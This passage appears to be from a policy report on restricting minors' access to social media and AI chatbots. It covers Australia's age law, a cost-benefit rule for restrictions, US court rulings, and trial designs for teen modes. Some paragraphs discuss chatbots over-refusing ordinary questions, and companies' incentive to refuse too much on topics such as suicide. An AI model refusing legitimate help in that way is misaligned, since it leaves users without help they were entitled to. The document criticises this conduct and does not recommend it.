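Australian teenagers have shown little sign so far of moving from social media to chatbots. eSafety found no significant change, and Barnes and colleagues report that more teenagers said they had cut down on AI companions since the law (23% to 40%, depending on age) than said they used them more (8% to 12%). Those ranges include teenagers of 16 and over, whom the law didn't cover, so the law may not be the reason they cut down. Both results are only mildly reassuring, because teenagers who still use Instagram don't need a replacement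 for it.

Some children tried other platforms. The share using Pinterest, which the law didn't cover, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, and the share using Reddit, which it did cover, rose from 6.1% to 9.4%. eSafety cautions that these increases may be ordinary changes in popularity.

The most relevant case for chatbots is Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats with minors. Many of its users were attached to particular characters, so they had a strong reason to try the smaller services that tried to attract them afterwards. A ban by one company also leaves teenagers free to use every rival, unlike a law that covers ten platforms at once. No published study seems to have followed the teenagers Character.AI turned away. Some may have lost interest and slept better, and others may have found a companion with fewer safeguards. Character.AI's records could show how many left, but not where they went or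 how they felt afterwards.

### Bad enforcement or a bad idea?

Commentators have drawn different conclusions from the Australian results. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study assessing early evidence of association*, Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, concludes that "a simple ban is ineffective". Amrit Kaur Purba, who wrote a commentary on the same study, says in Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia's Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily* that passing a restriction is not the same as enforcing it. Haidt and Rausch, writing with Ravi Iyer, see early success. Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* reports their point that platforms removed 4.7 million accounts belonging to under-16s.

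The number of removed accounts is a poor measure of success, because a child can have several accounts and open new ones. Among children in eSafety's survey who had an account before the law, about a third said they had lost one, but most still had at least one account three months later.

Woodward and Purba disagree partly because "the ban failed" can mean that platforms didn't carry out the checks, that teenagers got past them, or that teenagers stayed off social media and were no better off. The Australian evidence is mainly about missing or weak checks, which stricter enforcement could fix. It includes almost nothing on whether 14-year-olds who actually leave social media benefit, as the law assumes they do.

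Supporters of a ban can't blame enforcement indefinitely, though, because a government has to choose between rules based on how companies and teenagers will actually respond to them. If platforms start checking ages properly and most 15-year-olds still get in because their friends are there, the ban is a bad policy even if social media is harmful. South Korea's night-time ban on online games, which Mansfield and colleagues cite as having had no apparent effect, is a warning that this can happen.

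Teen modes can likewise fail in their implementation. A chatbot may still talk like a friend, or an account may stay in the adult version after its user gives her age as 13, and OpenAI could correct both. The tests don't measure whether a less friendly chatbot is better for teenagers, and it might not be even if every chatbot passed every criterion.

Later surveys may add to the evidence from Australia. eSafety scheduled further rounds for the middle and end of 2026 but appears to have published only the three-month results so far, and Barnes and colleagues planned to question their participants again in December. eSafety also intends to compare children who lost their accounts with children who kept them. Differences between these groups may not result from losing an account, because children who kept theirs by giving a false age or with their parents' help probably differed from the others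 before the law began.

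## How much evidence a restriction should need

Suppose two people have read every study of chatbots and agree there is a 30% chance that romantic roleplay harms teenagers. One says companies shouldn't restrict it because nobody has proved harm. The other says 30% is far too high a risk to take with a child. They disagree about whether harm or safety has to be proved, and another survey won't settle that unless it changes their estimate a lot. Much of the public dispute is like this. The National Academies and the US Surgeon General, for example, differed partly over which of the two researchers had to show.

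### A rule for deciding

How sure we should be before restricting something depends on how bad each mistake would be and on how well the restriction works. Four quantities matter:

- *p* is the probability that the exposure is harmful.
- *H* is how much harm it does if it is harmful.
- *e* is the share of that harm the rule would prevent, after allowing for leaky filters, missed minors and users who go elsewhere.
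- *C* is the rule's cost, including the help teenagers lose and the age checks adults go through.

The rule's expected reduction in harm is *p* × *e* × *H*, so the rule is worth having when this exceeds *C*, that is, when *p* > *C*/(*e* × *H*).

Suppose a certain kind of conversation causes 100 serious illnesses a year if it is harmful, and the rule's drawbacks are about as bad as 10 illnesses. *C* is then a tenth of *H*. If the rule prevents all the harm, *p* only has to exceed 10%. If it prevents a fifth of the harm, it prevents at most 20 illnesses, so *p* must exceed 50%. If it prevents less than a tenth, it isn't worthwhile even if the harm is certain. A weak rule therefore needs stronger evidence than an effective one with the same drawbacks.

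Some downsides shrink when a rule is weak, because a teenager who gets around a ban also keeps the homework help. If every downside shrank in proportion to *e*, the threshold would stay at 10%. But adults have to prove their age whether or not minors get past the check.

Haidt and Rausch's argument for a preponderance of the evidence has no term for *e*. This omission matters a great deal in Australia, where the number of children using the restricted platforms fell by only about a twentieth. If the law caused the whole fall and harm fell in proportion, *e* was about 0.05. Even someone certain that social media is harmful could then defend the ban only if its downsides amounted to less than a twentieth of that harm. Better enforcement could raise that limit in a way that more research on depression could not.

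The formula also shows what a demand for proof assumes. Someone who wants to be 95% sure before accepting a rule is treating its costs as almost equal to the harm it could prevent. That might be reasonable for a ban on all chatbots, but it is absurd for instructions on suicide. (This *p* is not the "p-value" in scientific papers. A small study can fail to reach statistical significance and still leave the probability of harm near 50%.)

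Nobody can measure the four quantities exactly, and comparing depression with lost privacy requires a value judgement. But the formula helps show which quantity people disagree about. Critics who call the correlations tiny are mostly disputing *H*, while those who attribute the correlations to loneliness are disputing *p*, and evidence about one won't resolve a dispute about the other.

### Where precaution works and where it fails

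Under the precautionary principle, people should act against a serious danger before anyone has proved it. By the formula, this is right when *H* is large, *C* is small and *e* isn't negligible. The case is especially strong when the harm is irreversible but the rule can be reversed. A company can't undo a death from a crash diet, but it can quickly lift a block on crash-diet plans if the block proves unnecessary.

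The argument fails when its supporters leave out *C*. Haidt and Rausch presume that a technology that radically alters childhood is harmful until someone shows otherwise, which amounts to setting *p* at 100%. Even then, a rule that does more harm than it prevents would not be justified.

A restriction can also create a grave risk. About 8% of the English pupils who had used a chatbot for mental health support had no help from anywhere else that year. If 1,000 suicidal teenagers turned to a chatbot that refused to discuss suicide, and the same share had no other help, about 80 would be left with none. If the refusal led even one of them to attempt suicide instead of calling a helpline, that harm might also be irreversible. Precaution alone is therefore not enough to choose between talking and refusing, because either could lead to a death.

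Age checks place a much smaller burden on each adult, but they affect many adults. Suppose a service has one million minors and nine million adults, and proving their age costs each adult the equivalent of $5 in time and privacy. The total is $45 million. If the exposure would seriously harm one minor in 1,000 and the rule prevents a fifth of those cases, it protects 200 minors at $225,000 each. If there is only a 10% chance that the exposure is harmful at all, the cost per expected case prevented is $2.25 million. That may be a fair price for preventing a death, but it is far too high for preventing a bad week. Some of the loss of privacy is also irreversible, because people can't change their faces if a company leaks their scans.

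### What American courts require

American judges face a version of this problem because the First Amendment limits what governments may restrict. The majority in the Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc., et al. v. Paxton* (2025) distinguished three tests:

| Test | When judges use it | What the law must do |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law targets protected speech because of its content | Serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means |
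| Intermediate scrutiny | The law burdens protected speech only incidentally | Advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary |
| Rational basis | The law restricts only unprotected speech, such as obscenity | Have a rational connection to a legitimate aim |

In *Brown, et al. v. Entertainment Merchants Assn. et al* (2011), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and struck down a California law against selling or renting violent video games to minors. California admitted that it couldn't show a direct causal link to harm. The majority held that the state "bears the risk of uncertainty" and that "ambiguous proof will not suffice". Nearly all the research was correlational. The psychologist whose work California mainly relied on also conceded that the effects were about as large as those of television violence, and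 that Bugs Bunny cartoons had the same effects.

The justices also doubted that the law would do much good, which is a question about *e*. The law did not cover cartoons, and it allowed a parent, aunt or uncle to give a child the restricted games. California argued that games were special because they were interactive, but the majority replied that children had been choosing the plots of adventure books since at least 1969. A state that restricted bloody stories written with a chatbot would probably get the same answer. It would have a better argument that interactivity matters when a chatbot responds to one child's despair, because an adventure book can't do that.

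Justice Samuel Alito agreed that the law was invalid, in his view because its wording was imprecise. But he warned the majority against assuming that a new technology is the same as an old one, and said its effects on society might become apparent only with time. This is close to the precautionary argument. The majority answered that the studies were about the new technology and still didn't show enough.

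*Paxton* was about a Texas law that makes websites check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. Six justices applied intermediate scrutiny. They reasoned that minors have no right to material that is obscene for them, so the law burdens adults' rights only incidentally. Texas therefore didn't have to choose the least restrictive method, such as filters on children's devices, and it didn't have to stop children from finding similar material elsewhere.

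Texas also needed little scientific evidence of harm. The Supreme Court cited its 1968 decision in *Ginsberg v. New York*, which upheld a ban on selling sexual material to minors even though the justices doubted that the legislature's finding of harm was an accepted scientific fact. Because this reasoning depends more on the kind of speech than on the data, it would help a state defend a ban on explicit sexual roleplay with minors, but would do little for a law against diet advice or innocent romance, which aren't obscene.

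### The rulings of 2026

Courts have recently been more willing to uphold laws on social media. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (June 2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an Ohio law that requires a parent's consent before a child under 16 opens an account. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and TikTok, had challenged the law. In the lead opinion, Judge Clay acknowledged that much of the evidence showed only correlation, but still found that Ohio had satisfied strict scrutiny.

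Clay gave two main reasons for treating Ohio's law differently from California's. Ohio's law did not restrict which ideas children could see, and its evidence was about depression and body dysmorphia, which are more serious than brief feelings of aggression. The first reason is fair. The second bears on the size of *H* but doesn't show that social media causes depression. Clay relied heavily on the advisory in which the Surgeon General asked whether researchers had shown social media to be safe. He also faulted NetChoice for not showing that other media do the same harm. This shifts part of the burden of proof from the state to its opponents, which is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's statement that the state bears the risk of uncertainty.

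In *Flawed appellate decision upholding an online parental consent mandate merits reversal*, Calvert (2026) criticises the ruling as exceedingly deferential to Ohio on the evidence of harm. The ruling's analysis is also the view of only one judge, since Judge Batchelder agreed with the result but thought NetChoice had failed at an earlier step, and Judge Ritz dissented.

Another case depended almost entirely on the burden of proof. In October 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, also a federal appeals court, rejected NetChoice's challenge to a Georgia law that requires age checks for all users and a parent's consent for those under 16. To strike down the whole law, NetChoice had to show that a substantial number of its applications were unconstitutional compared with its legitimate ones. According to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026), NetChoice hadn't even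 supplied a full list of its members that the law covered. In the passages Reason quotes, the judges did not weigh the evidence on mental health, so Georgia's win isn't evidence either way on whether social media harms teenagers.

The same appeals court let Florida bar under-14s from social media with addictive features because the law doesn't regulate content (The Straits Times, *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media*, 2026). A California judge refused to block a law on addictive feeds, and regarded a personalised feed as a "mirror" of the user's interests rather than as speech (Stanciuc, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, 2026). But Clay treated choosing posts for a feed as protected editorial work.

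These rulings favour laws on access and design over laws on content, although a ban on access takes far more away from teenagers than a narrow content rule does. They are also hard to apply to chatbots, whose design features consist largely of words. A law that stops a chatbot from writing "I'll miss you" regulates what it says, unlike a law that stops an app from scrolling endlessly.

There is little case law on chatbots. Moen (2026) found in *ai chatbot lawsuits* that by October 25, 2026, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, and only one had issued a substantive ruling, in Megan Garcia's case in May 2025. Companies still face growing legal pressure. Courts have rejected their attempts to use Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026).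 Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general announced lawsuits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026.

### When a company sets its own rules

The First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies, so OpenAI can stop its chatbot from role-playing as a boyfriend without having to justify the decision in court. Voluntary rules can also make a law harder to defend. In the video game case, the Supreme Court noted that the industry's own age ratings already did much to keep seriously violent games from minors, which left California's law only a modest gap to fill.

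A company still has good reason to test its rules, because its incentives distort its judgement. A dangerous reply can lead to a lawsuit, but a refusal rarely does, since a teenager who gets a helpline number and gives up may never know what she missed. The company will therefore tend to ignore part of *C* and refuse too much on subjects such as suicide. Warmth and flattery keep people talking, so it is tempted to restrict them too little.

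A company shouldn't have to meet strict scrutiny, because it can reverse a rule in days and its users can switch to a competitor. Nor should it need a randomised trial before refusing to write erotica for a 14-year-old. But it should use the decision rule above and publish rough estimates of all four quantities so that outsiders can dispute them.

It should also borrow two questions from the courts. One is whether a narrower rule would prevent nearly as much harm. The other is whether the company allows the same material elsewhere, as California did with cartoons. A rule that withholds diet plans in a company's chatbot has a low *e* if the company's video app recommends extreme diet videos.

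### Four rules compared

The figures in this table are rough guesses meant to illustrate the decision rule. *C* and *e* are the hard ones to estimate, and *e* allows for teenagers who go elsewhere.

| Rule | *C* as a share of *H* | *e* | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to give suicide methods to anyone | 0.5% | 10% | 5% |
| Bar sexual roleplay with minors | 5% | 30% | 17% |
| Make the chatbot much less warm with minors | 20% | 40% | 50% |
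| Bar minors from general chatbots | 40% | 50% | 80% |

Readers who disagree with these guesses can substitute their own. Doubling the estimated downside of the first rule raises its threshold only to 10%, while halving the estimated downside of the last rule still leaves its threshold at 40%.

A rule against giving out suicide methods prevents only a small share of the harm, because people can find methods elsewhere. It is still easy to justify, since the harm is death and hardly anyone loses much under the rule. The evidence that detailed news reports lead people to copy a method is enough to put *p* well above 5%. The rule applies at every age, so it needs no age checks. Refusing to talk about suicide at all would take far more away from users and would need a separate justification.

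**Sexual roleplay.** The SAFE-Teen tests showed that chatbots can follow this rule fairly reliably, but some minors will go undetected and others will switch to another app. The research on sexual content is contradictory, although the rule needs only a 17% chance of harm to be justified. The strongest reason for the rule is still the moral one, which the formula leaves out because it covers only consequences.

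**Emotional warmth.** Young people in Kim's experiment more often preferred the warmer chatbot, and those who did were under more stress than the others. The Chinese study that followed adolescents over time found no sign that dependence on AI led to later depression or anxiety. A probability above 50% is therefore hard to defend. A narrower rule could forbid only claims to have feelings and pleas to stay. If its drawbacks equaled 2% of *H* and it prevented 20% of the harm, *p* would need to exceed only 10%, which is much easier to defend on the present evidence.

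**Access.** A ban on general chatbots takes away homework help and emotional support, and it makes adults prove their age. The guess that it would prevent half the harm is optimistic compared with Australia's early results. If it prevented 40% or less, no evidence of harm could justify this burden. No research on chatbots comes close to supporting a probability of 80%. A ban on apps that mainly sell artificial partners is easier to defend because teenagers would lose much less. With a burden of 5% of *H* and an *e* of 25%, the threshold would be 20%, close to the one for sexual roleplay.

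## How a company can test whether a restriction helps

Most of the figures in that table are guesses, but a company could measure several of them. It decides which users get a restriction and when, so it can run experiments that outside researchers can't. Suppose a company is considering a plainer chatbot for minors that never claims to have feelings and never asks them to stay in the conversation. A product team, or a regulator checking its work, could test whether the change helps as follows.

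### Decide what to estimate

"Does the plainer version help teenagers?" is too vague to test. The team should begin by writing down the *estimand*, the exact quantity that the study is supposed to estimate:

- **Whose outcome:** all users aged 13 to 17, including those the age check misses
- **Which outcome:** the score on a depression questionnaire
- **Compared with what:** the present teen mode, not life without a chatbot
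- **Over how long:** twelve weeks from the switch

Changing any of these choices can change the answer. If depression improves by 0.06 SD among teenagers who get the plainer version, but the age check reaches only 60% of minors, the average improvement among all minors is 0.036 SD. Designers need the 0.06 figure to judge whether a plainer manner works, and regulators need the 0.036 figure to judge the rule as the company enforces it. A company that gave regulators the 0.06 figure would overstate the benefit by two-thirds.

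The team also has to decide how to count teenagers who leave. If 1,000 teenagers get the plainer version and the 100 who were most attached to the old one quit in the first week, a survey of the other 900 could show good results even if those 100 are miserable on another app. Researchers usually follow everyone and analyse them by the version they were offered, which statisticians call *intention to treat*.

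A well-defined estimand can be very narrow, as in the Facebook and Instagram deactivation experiments. Allcott and colleagues measured the effect of five *additional* weeks off a platform among adults who used it for more than 15 minutes a day and would leave it for $25 a week. They warn that the effect could differ for people who refused the money, or if many users left at once.

### Separate replies, behaviour and well-being

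A restriction changes what the chatbot writes, which may change what the teenager does, which may change how she is.

| Level | Example of a measure | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| The reply | Share of replies that claim feelings or plead with the user to stay | Test conversations and samples of real ones |
| The user's behaviour | Use after midnight, contact with a helpline, time spent with friends | Product records and questionnaires |
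| The user's well-being | Depression, loneliness, sleep, disordered eating | Repeated questionnaires, interviews or health records |

Benchmarks test only the first level, the quality of the chatbot's replies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compared the August and October versions of GPT-5 on difficult conversations. The score for handling emotional reliance rose from 0.507 to 0.976 out of 1, and the score for mental health rose from 0.273 to 0.926. The replies improved greatly, but the scores don't show that anybody became less dependent on ChatGPT or less depressed.

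OpenAI published its first tests for under-18s in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). It built them from some of the hardest cases and warns that the scores don't estimate how often bad replies occur in ordinary use. Even two measures of replies can disagree. One of the new models, GPT-5.6 Sol, did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies during what it calls "online experimentation", presumably with real users. It released the model and promised to investigate the difference. If a company can already compare two models' replies with real users, it has most of what it needs to compare the models' effects on those users.

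A company can easily measure how teenagers use its chatbot, but it can also misread the results. Fewer late-night chats could mean that teenagers are asleep, or that they are talking to another chatbot. Well-being is harder to measure, and the choice of questionnaire matters. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of an AI tool for students, measured good and bad feelings separately and found that the tool seemed to work mainly by increasing the good ones. A questionnaire that covered only depression and anxiety could have missed most of that benefit.

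The same trial shows why a comparison group is essential. Loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, but faster among students who had the tool. Without a comparison group, the team would have credited the tool with the whole drop, when part of it probably came from students making friends. The before-and-after test of ChatGPT for Teens has this weakness because it lacks a comparison group.

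### Stagger the rollout at random

Companies often release a change to some users before others. If they choose the order by lot, the delay becomes a randomised trial:

1. List the accounts that will get the plainer version, and invite their users to answer questionnaires.
2. Assign each account at random to one of three groups.
3. Switch one group in September, another in December and the last in March.
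4. Survey all the groups just before every switch and again in March.

Until December, the team can compare the September group with everyone else. From December to March, it can compare the two groups that have switched with the one that hasn't.

Staggering the rollout is ethical if nobody yet knows whether the change helps, or if the company couldn't have given it to everyone on the first day anyway. Choosing who gets it first by lottery is then at least as fair as starting with the most convenient country. It would be wrong to delay a fix that the company already knows it needs, such as one that stops a chatbot from giving out suicide methods.

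The comparison in this design ends when the last group switches, so it will miss a harm or benefit that takes two years to develop. Teenagers who dislike the plainer version can also borrow an account from a friend in the other group, which makes the two groups more alike and the effect look smaller. The team can reduce this second problem by assigning whole schools or towns, but it will then need a larger sample.

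A chatbot trial can also reduce the expectancy effects that weaken the social media trials. A teenager can agree to help compare two versions without being told which one she has. She may guess from how it responds, so the team should ask her at the end which version she thought she had.

### Compare two protective versions

A company could not justify putting users who may be suicidal in a control group without protection, but it can randomly assign them to one of two protective versions. Both versions might refuse to discuss suicide methods, give a helpline number and keep talking, but only one would also offer to help the user write a message to an adult they trust. The company would then compare how many users in each group had contacted another person by the next day.

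The trial is acceptable only if informed clinicians are unsure which version is better, a condition called *equipoise*. Some might worry that the offer feels pushy and ends the conversation. An independent board should see the results as they come in and be able to stop the trial if one version is clearly doing worse.

The design can show which version is better, but not whether either is better than no restriction. If both are equally harmful, the trial will show no difference. A company could also make its preferred version look good by testing it against a poorly designed one, so people outside the product team should approve both versions.

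### Compare users around their 18th birthday

If accounts leave teen mode on the user's 18th birthday, the company can compare users just under 18 with users just over 18. This is the regression discontinuity design that Barnes and colleagues tried in Australia. A jump in an outcome at the birthday would be an estimate of the effect of teen mode.

The ethics are easier here than in a trial, because the company withholds nothing for the sake of the study. The main problem is that other things also change at 18. In many countries, people can start buying alcohol, and patients move from children's to adult mental health services. The team should look for the same jump in records from before teen mode existed, since teen mode could not have caused it then. False birthdates are another problem. An unusually large number of accounts with stated ages just over 18 suggests that people are entering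 false birthdates to get past the rule.

Even a clean result applies only to users close to adulthood, so it can't show whether a restriction helps a 13-year-old. Because the comparison covers only the months on either side of a birthday, it also can't show what several years in teen mode would do. Users who know that romantic roleplay will become available on their birthday may also have found it elsewhere long before.

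### Compare regions or accounts that switch at different dates

If a law or an engineering schedule determines which places get a restriction first, the team has a natural experiment like the earlier one with two neighbouring countries. The team doesn't have to assign anyone to a group, but it still needs permission to use the data.

The team can check whether the places would have changed differently anyway by looking at adults, because the restriction doesn't apply to them. Suppose low mood improves by 1 point more among teenagers in the country with the new teen mode than among those in its neighbour, but also by 0.6 points more among adults. Something else probably improved everyone's mood in that country, so a better estimate of the restriction's effect is 0.4 points. This check fails if something else affected only teenagers, such as a change in the exam timetable.

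If a company compares a country that has the restriction with one that doesn't, a long teachers' strike in one of them could produce the entire difference, however many teenagers answer the survey. Introducing the restriction in twenty regions on different dates would give much better evidence.

If regions switch to the restricted chatbot on different dates, the team should compare each region only with those that haven't switched yet. Suppose region A switched in January and its teenagers are still improving by 1 point a quarter because of it. Region B switches in April, and its teenagers improve by 0.5 points in the first quarter. Someone who compares B with A will conclude that the restriction made B's teenagers 0.5 points worse.

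Accounts that switch to the restricted chatbot on different dates are harder to compare if age prediction determines the order. The accounts flagged first may belong to the youngest or most active users, who differ from the rest in ways that also affect mood. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data, the results differed from their experimental results in unpredictable directions. A company should therefore randomise if it can do so ethically.

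### Work out how many teenagers the study needs

A study's *power* is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, together with a 5% two-sided test, which means that a restriction with no effect would still produce a "significant" benefit or harm one time in 20. If *d* is the difference in SDs, each of two equal groups needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

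people. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a yes-or-no outcome that affects a share *p*₁ of one group and *p*₂ of the other, the formula is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

| What the team wants to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| An improvement of 0.2 SD | About 400 |
| An improvement of 0.06 SD | About 4,400 |
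| The same improvement when the restriction reaches only 60% of minors | About 12,000 |
| A fall from 10 to 8 per 10,000 in a rare severe outcome | About 350,000 |
| The same fall when the restriction reaches only 60% of minors | About 1,000,000 |

Six weeks off Facebook produced an improvement of 0.06 SD, so that is a realistic target for a change to a chatbot's manner. Halving the effect quadruples the sample needed to detect it. In a study that recruits all minors, for example through schools, an age check that misses 40% of them lowers the average effect to 0.036 SD, because those minors get no benefit, and almost triples the required sample.

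Several practical matters change these numbers:

- If only one invited teenager in ten answers the questionnaires, the company has to invite 44,000 per group to get 4,400. Those who answer may also be unlike those who don't.
- Asking about mood before the switch as well as after it helps. If the two scores correlate at 0.6, adjusting for the earlier one reduces 4,400 to about 2,800.
- Assigning whole schools raises the number, because pupils in one school resemble each other. With 50 participants per school and a correlation of 0.02 between schoolmates, it roughly doubles.
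- The birthday comparison needs about four times as many people as a trial, because it has to separate the jump from the gradual trend with age. That is about 17,500 on each side for 0.06 SD. It therefore suits product records, which cover everyone, better than questionnaires.

The team should choose *d*, the smallest effect that would justify the restriction, before seeing any results. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of 1,131 Character.AI users, set its smallest association of interest at 0.10. If a company decided that a benefit below 0.10 SD wasn't worth the loss of a warmer chatbot, it would need only about 1,600 people per group.

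### Review the harms that are too rare for a trial

In a trial with 4,400 teenagers per group, a severe outcome that affects 10 in 10,000 would occur about four times in the unrestricted group. If the restriction prevented a fifth of those cases, there would be about three or four in the restricted group, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Even if a group of 4,400 had no cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7 in 10,000, so the absence of serious incidents in a trial of this size is very weak reassurance.

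Emotional dependence may be nearly as hard to study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of users active in a given week show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If teenagers have the same rate, a trial of 8,800 teenagers would include only about 13 who show these signs in a typical week. Detecting the effect of a restriction that halved the rate would take about 31,000 teenagers per group.

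A large company may have enough young users for groups of 350,000, but it usually can't see outcomes such as suicide attempts. A teenager who attempts suicide doesn't report it to the chatbot's maker, and the account just becomes inactive. Measuring such outcomes requires hospital or death records and careful rules for linking them to accounts.

The company should therefore review serious incidents one by one, in addition to running trials. For each incident, people outside the product team should read the full conversation and ask:

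1. Was the user a minor, and did the account have the restrictions?
2. Did any reply break the company's own rules?
3. At what point could a different reply have brought in another person?
4. Would the proposed restriction have changed that reply, or did the failure come from something else?

A review like this can reveal a broken safeguard from a single case, but companies have to pool data to estimate whether such cases are becoming less common. If five companies used the same definitions and each ran a trial with 70,000 teenagers per group, together they would have 350,000 per group. They would have to publish their definitions first, because adding one company's count of "self-harm" cases to another's count of "crisis" cases would produce a precise number without a clear meaning.

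Public reports can add cases that companies never see. Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias, a Cornell researcher, have proposed registries where people report harms from technology, much as they report polluted waterways, according to the University of Cambridge. They would also add information about AI to existing records, such as death records. A registry is useful for spotting new kinds of failure but poor for measuring how often they happen, because reports will rise after news stories and nobody knows how many conversations went well.

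### Measure what the restriction takes away

A trial that measures only harm can find only reasons to restrict. The team should give the drawbacks the same attention.

To learn whether teenagers find help after a refusal or a referral, the team can ask a random sample, a day and a week later, whether they talked to anyone. Counting clicks on a helpline number is not enough, because a teenager may click and then hang up, or tell her sister without clicking anything.

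**Wrongful refusals.** Clinicians and teenagers should write ordinary questions that a chatbot ought to answer, such as how to support a friend with an eating disorder, and the team should count how often it refuses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new model is less likely to refuse harmless requests. But the card's separate tests for under-18s score whether replies stay within the limits for teenagers, so a model that refused every sensitive question could do well on them.

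Self-reports are a poor guide to what people switch to when they stop using an app. Allcott's team tracked the phones of participants who agreed, and found that other apps took up most of the time freed by leaving Facebook and all of the time freed by leaving Instagram. A chatbot study could track phones the same way, recording only which apps run, when and for how long, as eSafety's *Social media age restrictions evaluation* does with families who opt in. It should also look for chatbot use without an account. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, the Youth AI Safety Institute asked how easily a frustrated student could get a homework answer in a logged-out session.

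To measure how often its age check is wrong, the company should confirm the ages of a random sample of accounts, including those it classifies as adult. It could then report how many adults are in teen mode, how long they take to get out of it, and how many give up trying. The same sample would show how many minors the age check misses.

**Differences between teenagers.** The team should name in advance a few groups to check separately, such as younger teenagers, those with an earlier mental illness and those with no other source of help. Detecting a 0.06 SD difference in effect between two equal halves of the sample takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of 0.06 SD. If the team later runs 20 independent tests on other groups and there are no real effects, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level.

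### Get consent and protect privacy

Minors usually can't give full legal consent to research, so researchers ask a parent for consent and the young person for *assent*, or agreement to take part. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) requires outside researchers who want to study minors to describe their ethics review and explain how they will handle consent and assent, protect data, and respond if a participant discloses harm. A company should meet the same conditions in its own trials.

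The permission a study needs should depend on what it does. Counting refusals across thousands of accounts exposes nobody, so a plain notice that the company compares versions may be enough. Questionnaires about depression need the teenager's assent and normally a parent's consent. Linking an account to hospital records needs explicit agreement from both. Requiring parental consent will exclude teenagers who hide their chatbot use from their parents, and they may be the ones a refusal hurts most. An ethics board could include more of them by applying the exception for "mature minors" in minimal-risk studies.

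If a questionnaire asks about suicidal thoughts, somebody qualified has to read the answers promptly and respond. The team has to accept that this may make both groups safer than ordinary users and so shrink the difference between them.

Asking users to donate their chats protects privacy but skews the sample. Only 237 of the 1,131 people in *The Rise of AI Companions* donated their chat histories, and the researchers had to model who was likely to donate so they could correct for the difference. They also had a language model paraphrase or summarise the excerpts they published so that nobody could identify the users. A company already holds everyone's conversations, so it could avoid the sampling bias by drawing a random sample. It could analyse the sample inside a secure system and give outside researchers only the totals, but it would need a legal basis for using the data and a date for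 deleting the extracts.

### Register the plan and publish the result

Before the trial starts, the team should publish a plan that states the effect it will estimate, the outcomes it will measure, the sample size and the analysis. Without this *preregistration*, the team could measure 60 outcomes and report only the three that improved.

The deactivation study shows how much this can matter. Its plan required the team to account for all 61 main and secondary outcomes, most of them political, when judging whether an effect was due to chance. The Instagram result had a p-value of 0.016 before this adjustment, below the usual cut-off of 0.05, but 0.14 after it, so it no longer passed the team's own test. The Facebook result passed either way.

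That study was a partnership with Meta, but the unpaid academics had the final say over the plan, the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. A company that keeps the right to shelve a result, as Meta did with Project Mercury, can't expect people to believe the results it releases. Publishing a null result also helps other companies, which might otherwise copy a restriction that does nothing.

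Outsiders need enough data to check a company's work. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act, the first time it had done so with a chatbot (Hajdari, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). Approved researchers will be able to request data to assess whether OpenAI's measures against serious risks are adequate (Vermeulen and Lemoine, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026). The obligations begin in January 2027, but it isn't yet clear how far they cover chats that don't search the web, which include most of the conversations that matter here. Researchers could use the records for the comparisons of birthdays and regions, but they couldn't run a randomised trial because they wouldn't control who gets which version.

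Orben and Matias suggest that panels of experts or members of the public decide how much evidence is needed before anyone starts testing a remedy. To encourage cooperation, a panel would require less evidence if a company obstructed independent research and was not open about its own tests. The company could then no longer gain time by limiting the evidence.

### Fix the consequences in advance

Before the trial, the team should write down which results would lead it to loosen or tighten the restriction, because a team that has spent a year building a teen mode will probably find reasons to keep it whatever the trial shows. Suppose the team decides that the plainer version is worth its drawbacks only if depression improves by at least 0.06 SD. With 4,400 teenagers per group, the 95% confidence interval will extend about 0.04 SD either side of the estimate.

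| Estimated improvement | 95% confidence interval | Action agreed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 SD | 0.03 to 0.11 | Keep the restriction |
| 0.04 SD | 0.00 to 0.08 | Keep it for now, run a larger trial, and lift it on a set date if that trial doesn't support it |
| 0.01 SD | −0.03 to 0.05 | Lift it, because a worthwhile benefit is unlikely |
| −0.06 SD | −0.10 to −0.02 | Lift it at once and look for the cause |

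The plan should also set limits on acceptable drawbacks. For example, the team might agree to rewrite the restriction if it causes more than two extra wrongful refusals per 100 legitimate questions, even if mood improves. If 13-to-15-year-olds benefit and 16-to-17-year-olds clearly don't, the company could lift the restriction for the older group, provided the study was large enough to compare the two groups.

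The company needs a separate trigger for tightening restrictions, because serious failures can happen before a trial is finished. For example, it could impose a restriction immediately after two incidents of the same kind within three months, and let it expire after a year unless a study supports it. The rules on suicide methods and on sexual roleplay with minors should stay outside this process, though the company should still measure how often the filter fails.

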